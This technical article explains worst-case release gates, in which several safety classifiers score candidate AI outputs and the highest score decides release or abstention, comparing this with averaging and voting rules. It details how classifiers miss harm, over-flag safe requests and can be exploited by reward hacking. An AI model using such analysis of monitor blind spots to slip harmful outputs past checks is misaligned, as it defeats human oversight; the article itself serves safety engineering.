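# Choosing and releasing AI outputs by the worst score across several safety classifiers

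## How a worst-case release gate works

A worst-case release gate decides which output of a generative AI system, if any, reaches the user. Language models generate text partly at random, so one prompt can yield many different outputs, some safer than others. The system generates several of these candidates, and several safety classifiers (models or rules that estimate how harmful an output is) score each one. The system judges each candidate by its worst score, which is the highest harm score any classifier gives it. It picks the candidate with the lowest worst score and releases it only if that score is low enough. Otherwise it abstains, releasing no candidate, and the user gets a refusal, a fixed safe reply or a referral to a human reviewer.

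A worst-case release gate uses several classifiers because they err in different ways. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, compared 18 classifiers. Some blocked large amounts of safe content, while others, including WildGuard and several versions of Llama Guard, were much more likely to let harmful content through than to block safe content. An engineer with several such classifiers seldom knows which of them is right about a particular output, so the worst-case rule treats any of them as possibly right and acts on the most severe estimate. The collection of classifiers used in this way is called the uncertainty set. It protects the user from a harmful candidate only if at least one classifier in the set does not understate the harm.

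### Guard models, reward models and best-of-N

A guard model classifies content as safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, identifies which policy it breaks, according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with NVIDIA. Some products screen the user's prompt, some the output, and some both. A release gate depends on output screening, which can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request, such as an inappropriate picture generated from a harmless prompt.

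Developers train such classifiers on examples of the kinds of content they want to tell apart. Many classifiers return a number instead of just a label. For example, Google's Text Moderation Service scores text by how likely it is to belong to a category such as violence or profanity, according to BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety. A risk score estimates how likely an output is to be harmful on a scale from 0 to 1, so a higher score is worse.

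Unlike harm scores from safety classifiers, reward model scores measure how good or helpful an output is, so higher is better. Developers typically train a reward model by collecting pairs of responses to the same instruction, labeling which response people prefer, and fitting the model to those preferences. The most common way to use a reward model after training is best-of-N, which generates N candidates and returns the one with the highest reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that the method needs no extra training and works with almost any model, and that a larger N raises the chance of sampling a strong response.

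Drawing more candidates also raises the chance of sampling a response that exploits an error in the reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured this in *From Curiosity to Caution* on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When a single reward model chose the response, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. A worst-case release gate resembles best-of-N and shares this weakness to some degree, but it ranks candidates by their highest risk score instead of their reward, and it can return nothing.

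### From prompt to release

Write yᵢ for the i-th candidate and rₖ(yᵢ) for the risk score that the k-th classifier gives it. The procedure then runs as follows.

1. The model generates N candidates for the prompt.
2. Each of the K classifiers scores each candidate, which makes N × K scores.
3. The system takes each candidate's highest score as its worst-case score: W(yᵢ) = maxₖ rₖ(yᵢ).
4. It chooses the candidate with the lowest W.
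5. It releases that candidate if W is at or below a threshold t, and abstains if W is above t.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the first four steps with reward models in place of safety classifiers. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and scored each response by the lowest of its five rewards. They always returned the response with the highest score, however low that score was. Their minimum corresponds to the maximum in step 3 because a high reward is good and a high risk is bad.

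The fifth step also appears on its own in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), which defines a gate that accepts a single answer only if its score is at or below t. This score measures how unreliable the answer is, not how harmful, but it is compared with the threshold in the same way.

Choosing compares the candidates only with one another, so one of them always comes first, even if all of them are dangerous. The release gate then compares that winner with a fixed standard. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) lists four earlier robot control methods that lack such a gate. They generate several possible actions and carry out the top-scoring one, with no option to decline to act. The paper adds a step that decides whether to act or abstain.

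A system can also have a threshold but no gate, if it releases outputs that fail the threshold. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) describes a system that generates candidates in small batches and stops once the best one meets a threshold. If the batches run out first, the operator can have the system abstain or return the best candidate. Returning the best candidate still saves time on easy prompts, but it removes the protection on prompts where every candidate failed.

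Adding candidates (a larger N) can reduce the lowest worst-case score but never raise it, so abstention becomes rarer. Adding classifiers (a larger K) has the opposite effect, because an extra classifier can raise a candidate's worst-case score but never lower it. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (2026) recorded the effect of adding candidates in simulated robot control, with a rule that discards every action for which a verifier predicts a violation. The rule had nothing left to choose at 268 decisions with 5 candidates, 68 with 10, 3 with 30, and none with 50 or 75. The verifier makes mistakes, so these counts do not show that the actions that passed it were safe.

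The N × K scores also take time to compute. Twenty candidates and three classifiers require 60 scores for one prompt. Classifiers can run in parallel, but Artificial Analysis notes that a system may have to hold back generated content until an output check is complete. A gate that compares whole candidates cannot show the user the first sentence while the rest is still being generated.

### An example with two classifiers

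Suppose a prompt yields three candidates and the uncertainty set holds two classifiers.

| Candidate | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Average | Worst-case score | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Blocked | Blocked |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Blocked | Blocked |
| C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Released | Blocked |

At a threshold of 0.40, the gate releases C, even though A and B have a lower average score (0.30 against 0.35) and Classifier 1 alone would pick A and Classifier 2 alone would pick B. But A's low average depends on Classifier 1 being right. If Classifier 2 is right instead, A's risk is 0.50, while C's estimated risk is 0.35 under either classifier.

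At a threshold of 0.20, the system still chooses candidate C because the ranking does not depend on the threshold, but it releases nothing.

The example assumes that a score of 0.35 means the same thing from both classifiers. If Classifier 2 scored every output 0.30 higher than the evidence warranted, it would determine nearly every worst-case score. Taking the maximum therefore gives the most influence to the classifier that tends to give the highest scores, even if it is not the most accurate.

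### Safest candidate or most helpful candidate

The procedure described so far releases the candidate with the lowest worst-case score. A second form, closer to ordinary best-of-N, removes every candidate that any classifier scores above the threshold, then uses a reward model to pick the most helpful of the rest.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study this second form with a single safety classifier. In their main experiment, they sampled 256 responses to each of 714 test prompts, most of which came from collections of harmful requests. They filtered the responses with the guard model Llama Guard 3, then ranked those that passed with a separate reward model. To pass, a response needed a safety score of at least 0.95, equivalent to a risk score of at most 0.05. If no response passed, the system abstained. The design can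 be extended to several classifiers by requiring a response to pass all of them, but they did not test that version.

With the same candidates, classifiers and threshold, the two forms abstain on the same prompts, because the lowest worst-case score is above the threshold only if every candidate's is, and then the filter leaves nothing to rank. The forms can release different outputs only when two or more candidates pass. If the threshold in the example were 0.50, all three would pass. The first form would still release C, while the second would release the candidate that the reward model scores highest, which may well be A.

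Both forms have drawbacks. The candidate with the lowest risk score is often likely to be the most evasive one. Among twenty answers to a question about drug doses, for example, a reply that declines to name any dose will probably be rated safest. The second form avoids this, but it ignores differences in risk below the threshold, so a candidate at 0.01 has no advantage over one at 0.39. The reward model's scores also affect whether a harmful candidate that passed the filter is released, and Wachi and colleagues show that this can make matters worse as N grows.

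### Yes/no verdicts and the veto

Some classifiers return only a verdict, which can be written as 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. When all the scores are of this kind, the highest score is 0 only if every classifier labels the candidate safe. The worst-case rule then acts as a veto, because a single harmful verdict blocks the candidate.

The gate works the same way with numerical scores as with pass/fail verdicts. A candidate's highest score is at or below t exactly when all its scores are, so any one classifier can block a candidate by scoring it above t. Numerical scores also rank the candidates that pass. With pass/fail verdicts, these candidates all tie at 0, so the system needs another way to pick one, which in practice favors the second form and its reward model.

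In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) measured how adding judges with a veto changes which outputs are accepted. They took the six strongest of 15 open language models, formed every possible committee of one to six members, and had the committees review 492 database queries written by the same six models. A committee accepted a query only if every member judged it correct. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. Committees of four or five accepted few incorrect queries but also rejected more correct ones, because "every extra judge is another chance to veto". The experiment concerned faulty code, and the committees reviewed each query separately instead of choosing among several. Extending the pattern to vetoes over harmful content is an inference, but a cautious one, since adding a veto can never increase the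 number of outputs that pass.

### What misses and false flags cost

A miss is a harmful output that a classifier passes, and a false flag is a safe output that it marks as harmful. The literature has no standard terms for these errors. Wachi and colleagues use "false positive" to mean an output that the system wrongly accepts, as do Ullah and Serwadda, while Artificial Analysis uses it to mean one that the system wrongly blocks.

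When the gate misses a harmful output, the person harmed may be the user or someone who never used the system. The output could be anything from an offensive sentence to help with a weapon, and BlueDot Impact observes that a single successful attempt to get round the safeguards of a very powerful model could be catastrophic. Misses also matter in grading models, and *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses an ensemble of evaluators designed to keep them rare. Most of the models it tests produce few harmful responses, so the evaluators have to recognise those few.

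False flags keep people from getting answers they should have received. In June 2026 Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs). A flagged request goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from deeplearning.ai, the system can instead refuse. This is an example of falling back after a flag, not of the worst-case rule, because the classifiers screen requests and do not compare candidate outputs.

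Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions were affected and acknowledged that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though the model answered it normally a few days later. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that standard oncology vocabulary had set off the safeguards.

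These errors can affect some languages more than others. BlueDot Impact cites a finding that the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, is significantly more likely to mark a text as toxic if it is in German. Under a worst-case rule, one classifier with that bias can block safe German outputs even if the others handle German well.

Whether an operator should accept more false flags or more misses depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests accepting more false flags in clinical tools and child safety, where one miss can be unacceptable, and tolerating a few misses in consumer chat and creative tools, where needless refusals frustrate people. Safety cannot be the only criterion because, as *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) points out, a system that always abstains counts as safe by definition.

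False flags do less harm when a gate has several candidates than when it filters a single output. If a classifier wrongly blocks one safe candidate, the system can release another, and the user may never notice. The user gets nothing only if all N candidates fail. A harmful candidate goes out only if every classifier passes it and the system then chooses it. This protection is weaker if the classifiers miss the same outputs.

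## What the set of classifiers represents and what its worst case guarantees

Whether classifiers miss the same outputs depends on how they differ. An "ensemble" can mean retrained copies of one model, one judge run with several prompts, models from different makers, or detectors of different harms. The worst-case rule takes the maximum score in every case, but what it protects against depends on the type of ensemble.

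### Kinds of uncertainty set

Retrained copies of one model are the easiest set to build. The five reward models that Coste and colleagues trained all started from the same pretrained language model. The random seed changed only the starting values of the scoring layer on top and the order of the training examples, so disagreement among such copies reflects chance differences in training. If the training data contain no examples of some harm, every copy has the same gap.

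Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much shared pretraining matters. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data, but two reward models with different pretraining ranked a different candidate first out of 16 more than half the time. When one reward model picked the best candidate, others with the same pretraining tended to overrate that pick, so fine-tuned copies of a single base model make a narrow set.

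An engineer can also get several scores from one judge by rewording its instructions. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, put the same safety question to seven vision-language models in 15 wordings. The standard deviation of an input's score across the wordings averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. The models also made more mistakes on the inputs whose scores varied most. For Qwen3-VL-8B on the benchmark UnsafeBench, the error rate was 17% in the tenth of inputs whose scores varied least and 46% in the tenth whose scores varied most.

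A set of prompts shows how much a verdict depends on wording, but all the prompts use the same underlying model and have the same blind spots. The maximum score also rises as the engineer adds prompts. If scores followed a normal distribution, the highest of 15 would be about 1.7 standard deviations (0.28 to 0.52 on these figures) above their mean. This is a rough guide because scores between 0 and 1 cannot follow a normal distribution exactly.

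Models from different makers can differ much more. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked general-purpose language models to flag unsafe content in about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Some disagreement between makers may come from different definitions of harm. Taking the maximum score then holds each candidate to the strictest definition, which is as much a policy choice as a precaution against error.

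In all these sets, the members estimate the same quantity and the engineer does not know which estimate to trust. Detectors for different harms estimate different quantities. If one detector gives a candidate 0.05 for violence and another gives it 0.90 for breaching someone's privacy, both scores may be right. Taking the maximum requires the candidate to meet both limits. Similarly, BeaverTails, one of the benchmarks Hu used, labels a response unsafe if it falls into any of 14 harm categories.

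A good violence detector does not protect against privacy breaches, so each detector has to be accurate about its own harm. An engineer who also wants to guard against a detector's errors needs several classifiers for each harm. A threshold on the maximum score limits the probability of each harm separately, not the chance that at least one occurs. For example, two independent harms with a probability of 0.30 each both pass a threshold of 0.40, but the chance that at least one occurs is 0.51.

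### The basic guarantee

Write h(y) for the true harm of candidate y, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as the risk scores. It could stand for the share of careful reviewers who would judge the output harmful. The one-accurate-member condition is that, for this candidate, at least one classifier j does not understate the harm, so rⱼ(y) ≥ h(y). The maximum is at least as high as any single score, which gives

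W(y) = maxₖ rₖ(y) ≥ rⱼ(y) ≥ h(y).

The gate releases y only if W(y) ≤ t. A released candidate that meets the condition therefore has true harm of at most t.

The proof does not require the classifiers to err independently, and nobody has to know which one is right. The condition is weaker than "accurate" suggests, since a classifier that greatly overstates the harm also meets it. Without the condition, the inequality always fails, because if every score is below h(y), the highest score is too.

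If at least one classifier understates a released candidate's harm by at most ε, the candidate's true harm is at most t + ε. When harm is binary, a harmful output has h = 1, and few classifiers would score it at exactly 1. A score of 1 isn't necessary, because the gate blocks every harmful candidate that at least one classifier scores above t.

Every harmful candidate that the system could choose needs at least one classifier that scores it accurately, though this can be a different classifier for each candidate. An invented case with a threshold of 0.40 shows what happens when a harmful candidate has no accurate classifier.

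| Candidate | True harm | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Worst-case score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.75 | Blocked |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Blocked |
| R | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Released |

Classifier 1 catches P and Classifier 2 catches Q, but both understate the harm of R. The system picks R, the most harmful of the three, because it has the lowest worst-case score.

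### Whether one good classifier is enough

Coste and colleagues argue that taking the lowest reward prevents overoptimization, in which a system optimizes a score so hard that true quality falls, as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. The claim is sound if such a member exists for every output the system might produce, but it can easily be misread to mean that one good model in the set is enough.

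Hu's results show how much the looser version helps. Gemma-2-9B had the best overall score of the five models in the main ranking, and it missed 7.5% of the harmful items. Any set that includes Gemma would miss at most 7.5% of those items, because the set passes an item only if every member does. Only the other members can catch the items Gemma misses. A low miss rate can also come with many false alarms. Llama-3.1-8B missed almost as few harmful items as Gemma, but only because it flagged nearly everything.

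Experiments by Coste and colleagues, which used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality, support this. They saw no overoptimization when they picked the best of up to 12,500 candidates by the lowest of five rewards. When they trained the language model to raise that lowest reward, overoptimization shrank but did not disappear until they added a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training probably pushed the model towards outputs that all five reward models overrated, whereas best-of-N selection can only choose among outputs the original model already produces.

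Eisenstein and colleagues give an example of such an output, a long reply that fails to answer the user but that every reward model in the ensemble rated positively.

### Weighted averages of the classifiers

An engineer might suspect that the truth lies in some blend of the classifiers, with unknown weights. Allowing for every possible blend does not change the worst case for a fixed candidate. Let the weights wₖ be zero or more and add up to 1. Then

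Σₖ wₖ rₖ(y) ≤ Σₖ wₖ W(y) = W(y).

A weighted average of the classifiers' scores cannot exceed the highest single score, and it equals that score when all the weight is on the highest-scoring classifier. The worst weighted average is therefore the same as the worst single score. Including weighted averages also doesn't change the condition that at least one classifier be accurate, because if some weighted average does not understate the harm, the highest single score does not understate it either.

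Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, use this idea to explain what the worst-case rule assumes. They imagine an adversary who chooses the weights but pays a price, set by a number β, for moving away from equal weights. Converted from rewards to risk scores, the adversary's best result is

β log( (1/K) Σₖ exp(rₖ(y)/β) ).

For a candidate with scores of 0.10 and 0.50, this comes to 0.32 at β = 1 and 0.43 at β = 0.1. The result approaches the plain average, 0.30, as β grows and the maximum, 0.50, as β falls to zero. The worst-case rule is therefore right when an adversary can shift the weights without penalty, an assumption Hahami and colleagues compare to expecting a reward model to be arbitrarily wrong in some direction.

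### Random mixtures of candidates

Blending the classifiers makes no difference, but blending the candidates does. In the earlier example, A and B each scored 0.10 from one classifier and 0.50 from the other, while C scored 0.35 from both. Suppose the system tosses a fair coin and releases A or B. The expected score is 0.30 under Classifier 1 and 0.30 under Classifier 2, which is lower than C's 0.35 under either. The problem has changed from choosing one candidate to choosing a probability pᵢ for each:

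minimize over p: maxₖ Σᵢ pᵢ rₖ(yᵢ).

But the user still receives either A or B, and each has a score of 0.50 from one of the classifiers. Averaging each classifier's scores over the coin toss and then taking the maximum gives 0.30, while taking each candidate's maximum and then averaging gives 0.50.

Which figure matters depends on how the classifiers err. If the same classifier is right about both A and B, the expected true harm of the coin toss is 0.30, even if nobody knows which classifier that is. If Classifier 2 is right about A and Classifier 1 is right about B, both candidates have a true harm of 0.50, and the coin toss does not reduce it. The one-accurate-member condition allows this second case, so a guarantee for a mixture needs the stronger assumption that the same classifier does not understate the harm of any candidate in the mixture.

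Decision theorists disagree about the value of randomizing in general. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, study decision makers who dislike not knowing the probabilities they face. They show how to construct, for any such attitude to risk that meets a mild continuity condition, a problem in which a random decision beats every fixed one. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) finds that the value of randomizing depends on the decision criterion when a planner chooses between two actions. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, model someone who avoids randomizing in advance because it exposes them to more uncertain events without hedging against any of them. This reasonably describes the coin toss when a different classifier is right about each candidate.

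Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, built a system that chooses mixtures of this kind. For each prompt it has a set of candidates and a safe fallback reply, such as a refusal. It gives every candidate a helpfulness score and a risk score and subtracts the fallback's scores, leaving a gain in helpfulness mᵢ and an extra risk dᵢ. It then solves

maximize Σᵢ pᵢ mᵢ subject to Σᵢ pᵢ dᵢ ≤ T,

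where the probabilities add up to 1 and T is the risk budget. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The system draws its reply from the resulting probabilities, and it returns the fallback if it finds no solution.

The game in the title is between the model and a user who may be harmless or malicious. The model must use the same mixture in either case. Its payoff is the expected gain in helpfulness minus a penalty, μ(Σᵢ pᵢ dᵢ − T), where μ is the value between 0 and a limit β that minimizes the payoff. The penalty is therefore zero when the mixture is within budget and β times the excess when it is over. If β is large enough, the best mixture is always within budget, and the game reduces to the linear program.

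Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also prove a guarantee for imperfect scores. If every risk score is within ε of its true value, a mixture that meets a budget of T − 2ε on the estimated scores stays within T on the true ones. The error counts twice because each extra risk is the difference between two scores. They use one risk score per candidate, not a set of classifiers. Their method could be extended by applying the budget to each classifier separately, which would keep the problem linear, but they did not test this.

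One experiment compared the mixture with a filter on 440 unsafe instructions, each with 16 candidate replies that people had labeled. Both methods used risk scores from Llama Guard 3. The filter discarded replies above a risk cutoff and picked the most helpful of the rest. At its best cutoff, it chose a safe reply for 338 instructions, compared with 419 for the mixture. The mixture also beat a rule that always took the reply with the lowest risk score. These results are strong for a single classifier, but they don't show how a mixture would perform when several classifiers disagree.

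A budget on expected risk also guarantees less than a limit on the risk of each output. If the fallback has no risk and a candidate has a risk of 0.90, releasing the candidate one time in ten gives an expected risk of 0.09, which meets a budget of 0.10. But a user who asks ten times has a 65% chance of receiving the candidate at least once. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh suggest that operators who want predictable behavior can always release the candidate with the highest probability, but this can exceed the budget. For example, if a mixture releases a candidate with an extra risk of 0.50 60% of the time and the fallback otherwise, its expected extra risk is 0.30. Always releasing that candidate raises the expected extra risk to 0.50.

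### Putting scores on a common scale

Taking the maximum score across classifiers is meaningful only if a given score means the same thing for every classifier. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models trained on pairs of responses do not meet this requirement by default. Their training depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so a model that added 10 to every reward for that prompt would fit the data equally well. The lowest reward across several models may then depend on these arbitrary offsets instead of on the quality of the response.

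Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) instead subtracts a baseline from each reward before taking the minimum. The baseline is calculated from other responses to the same prompt and gives every model the same zero point.

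Classifiers trained on labels for individual outputs, such as toxicity ratings, do not have this problem with shifting zero points, but their scores can still be badly calibrated. If a classifier is calibrated, about 35% of the outputs it scores at 0.35 are harmful. All six general-purpose models in Hu's main test were overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found the same fault in specialized guard models, with significant miscalibration under adversarial conditions.

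Hu reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 with temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a single number fitted to labeled examples. Scaling makes scores easier to compare across models, but it does not change which items a model flags, so Llama-3.1-8B would still flag 85% of benign content. A well-calibrated model can also have a high miss rate. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five ranked models but the highest miss rate.

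The scale matters even with one classifier if the system averages its scores. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh used the logarithm of a probability as the risk score in most of their experiments. On that scale, an equal mixture of two candidates with harm probabilities of 0.01 and 0.81 has the same average score as a single candidate at 0.09, although the mixture's average probability of harm is 0.41.

An engineer who only needs to block candidates can give each classifier its own threshold, without putting the scores on a common scale. Ranking the candidates that pass still requires a common scale, which the engineer can create by replacing each score with its rank among labeled examples, as in conformal p-values.

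### How one bad classifier affects the gate

A broken classifier that gives every output 0.90 makes the gate abstain on every prompt at any threshold below 0.90. It also satisfies the one-accurate-member condition for every output whose true harm is at most 0.90, so the guarantee holds even though the system is useless. A classifier stuck at 0.38 does less obvious damage, because with a threshold of 0.40 it blocks nothing but hides every difference between candidates whose other scores are all below 0.38.

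Real classifiers are rarely this bad, but some come close. If a set included Llama-3.1-8B and its false flags on ten safe candidates were independent, all ten would fail 19% of the time. Candidates for the same prompt tend to be similar, so the true figure would probably be higher.

Choosing members by calibration does not reliably keep bad ones out. For each of seven models, Weng and colleagues selected the prompt whose probabilities best fitted a set of labeled examples. For Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B-IT, the selected prompt ranked inputs worse than chance, giving safe inputs higher risk scores than unsafe ones more often than not. These two prompts made more mistakes than a typical prompt but were selected because their mistakes were less confident.

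A member like this can block safe outputs and can also cause the system to release a harmful one. Suppose a good classifier gives a safe candidate 0.10 and underestimates a harmful one at 0.20. The system would release the safe candidate if it used this classifier alone. Now add a classifier that gives the safe candidate 0.45 and the harmful one 0.05. The worst-case scores become 0.45 and 0.20, so at a threshold of 0.40 the gate blocks the safe candidate and releases the harmful one.

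## The worst-case rule compared with averages, votes and uncertainty penalties

The worst-case rule acts only on the highest score, so a single bad classifier can do a lot of damage. Other rules use all the scores, or use one classifier and allow for its uncertainty. A classifier that scores everything too high affects these rules less, but most of them also give less weight to a classifier that is right when the others are wrong.

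### Formulas for combining scores

Let r̄(y) be the mean of the K risk scores for candidate y, and let s(y) be their standard deviation, calculated by dividing by K.

| Rule | How it judges candidate y |
|---|---|
| Maximum | maxₖ rₖ(y) |
| Mean | r̄(y) = (1/K) Σₖ rₖ(y) |
| m-of-K vote | Harmful if at least m classifiers score it above t |
| Mean with a disagreement penalty | r̄(y) + λ s(y), or r̄(y) + λ s(y)² |
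| Confidence bound on one model | r(y) + z e(y), where e(y) is the standard error of r(y) |

Averaging lets a low score offset a high one. Scores of 0.05 and 0.70 average 0.375, so a candidate that one classifier rates as dangerous would pass a threshold of 0.40. Coste and colleagues similarly argue that if one reward model overrates a response, averaging does not stop the system from exploiting the error.

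Votes range from strict to lenient, depending on how many of the K classifiers (m) must flag an output to block it. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tests spam filters with three votes, which flag a message if at least one detector flags it, if more than half do, or only if all do. The release gate uses the first of these, a veto by any one classifier (m = 1). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) adds a 75% supermajority for panels of language-model judges. If all the classifiers share a threshold t, an m-of-K vote compares the m-th highest score with t, and that score can also be used to rank candidates.

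If the classifiers err independently, requiring every one to flag an output multiplies their false-flag rates together, while letting any one flag it multiplies their miss rates, as *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) notes in its work on classifying speakers at city council meetings. For example, if two classifiers each flag 10% of safe outputs and miss 30% of harmful ones, letting either flag means the pair misses 9% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 19% of safe ones. Requiring both to flag means the pair misses 51% and wrongly flags 1%.

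A majority vote limits the damage from one broken classifier. In a two-of-three vote, if one classifier flags everything, either of the other two can block an output alone. If one flags nothing, the other two must both flag an output to block it. Under the one-vote veto, a classifier that flags everything would block every output, while one that flags nothing would only remove its own check.

The disagreement penalty is closely related to the maximum. With two classifiers, the standard deviation s is half the gap between the scores, so r̄ + s equals the higher score, and a λ between 0 and 1 gives a blend of the mean and the maximum. With K classifiers, the maximum never exceeds r̄ + √(K−1) s, so with five classifiers, a penalty of two standard deviations is always at least as strict as the worst-case rule.

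The form of the penalty affects its strength. In the earlier example, candidate A scored 0.10 and 0.50, while C scored 0.35 twice. A penalty on the standard deviation favors C once λ is above 0.25. A penalty on the variance, which Coste and colleagues used, favors C only once λ is above 1.25, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller. A value of λ tuned on rewards therefore should not be reused for risk scores between 0 and 1.

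A large uncertainty penalty can also lower the combined score when a classifier's risk estimate rises. Suppose two classifiers give 0.90 and 0.10, and the combined score is their mean plus twice their standard deviation (λ = 2), or 1.30. If the second classifier's estimate rises to 0.30, the combined score falls to 1.20 because the two estimates are now closer together. The mean and the maximum never fall when an estimate rises.

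The confidence bound needs only one model. If a classifier gives a candidate a score of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.06, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.42, so a gate with a threshold of 0.40 blocks the candidate. For rewards, where higher is better, the cautious choice is the lower end of the interval.

This bound is itself a worst case over many models. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, study rewards of the form θ·φ(y), where φ(y) is a list of numerical features of the response and θ holds the weight on each. Training gives an estimate θ̂ from n human comparisons. Liu and colleagues then consider every θ in a region around θ̂ that the data leave plausible, and prove that the lowest reward any of them gives is

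θ̂·φ(y) − z √( φ(y)ᵀ S φ(y) / n ),

where S describes how uncertain the weights are. The square root is the standard error, so the worst case over infinitely many models takes one short calculation. But all of these models use the same features. If the features do not distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one, none of the models will, and more training data will only narrow the interval around the wrong score.

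### The rules at the same false-flag rate

A fair comparison has to hold the false alarm rate constant, because giving another classifier a veto reduces misses partly by blocking more outputs of every kind. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives an example in which a set of classifiers raises an alarm if any one of them does. The best single classifier detected 46 of 49 cases, the best pair detected 48, and adding a third classifier did not increase detections. Each classifier kept its original threshold, which means the pair could also have raised more false alarms, so the paper treats its detection rates as upper limits.

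If the classifiers have false-flag rates of φ₁ to φ_K and their false flags are independent, a veto rule has a combined rate of 1 − Πₖ(1 − φₖ). With or without independence, the combined rate lies between the largest φₖ and the sum of them all. An engineer can keep it at or below α by holding each classifier to α/K, or to the slightly looser limit of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/K) if false flags are independent. Both limits require a higher threshold for each classifier, which then misses more harmful outputs on its own.

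An invented example shows the size of this effect. Two classifiers give raw scores, such as log-odds, instead of probabilities. Their scores for safe outputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Harmful outputs score 2 higher on average, with the same spread. The two classifiers err independently, and the operator accepts false flags on 1% of safe outputs.

One classifier alone needs a threshold of 2.33 and misses the 63% of harmful outputs that score lower. Under the maximum rule, each classifier may wrongly flag only about 0.5% of harmless outputs, which raises the threshold to 2.57. Each classifier then misses 72% of harmful outputs, and the rule misses the 51% that both miss. The mean of two independent scores varies less than either score, so its threshold is 1.64, and it misses 31%.

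Now suppose one classifier gives harmful outputs the same scores as safe ones. The operator does not know this and keeps the same thresholds.

| Rule | Misses if both detect the harm | Misses if one is blind |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 63% | 63%, or 99% if it is the blind one |
| Maximum | 51% | 71% |
| Both must flag | 42% | 92% |
| Mean | 31% | 82% |
| Mean plus half a standard deviation | 36% | 74% |

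The mean does well when both classifiers work because it combines weak evidence from each. It blocks a harmful output that scores 1.8 on both, which the maximum rule would pass because neither score reaches its threshold of 2.57. If one classifier can't detect the harm, the maximum does well because one high score is enough to block the output. With scores of 3.0 and 0, for example, the maximum rule blocks the output, but the mean is only 1.5 and the output passes.

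In exchange for this protection, the maximum misses more harmful outputs than the mean when both classifiers work. It misses fewer overall only if one of the two cannot detect the harm in more than about two-thirds of them. The mean with a small disagreement penalty is a good compromise in this example. It does 5 points worse than the plain mean when both classifiers work, and 2 or 3 points worse than the maximum when one cannot detect the harm.

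Statistical theory gives the best possible rule for each case. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that a test with a fixed false-flag rate misses least if it ranks outputs by how much more probable their scores are under "harmful" than under "safe". When both classifiers work equally well, this ranking is the same as ranking by the mean. When exactly one works, and either is equally likely to be the one, the best ranking uses

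log( ½ (exp(2r₁) + exp(2r₂)) ).

This is the softened maximum of Hahami and colleagues, described earlier, with β = ½. Its result is close to the maximum when the scores are far apart, but the lower score still has some effect.

The mean's advantage grows with the number of classifiers, as long as most of them work. The next table gives the miss rates for five independent classifiers, again with false flags on 1% of safe outputs.

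| Blind classifiers | Mean | Three-of-five vote | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 8% | 35% |
| 1 | 11% | 20% | 43% |
| 2 | 36% | 45% | 53% |
| 3 | 70% | 82% | 65% |
| 4 | 92% | 95% | 80% |

With five classifiers, taking the maximum score therefore performs best only when at least three cannot detect the harm. That would be unusual for general-purpose classifiers, but it is normal when each classifier detects a different harm, and averaging would then dilute the one relevant score.

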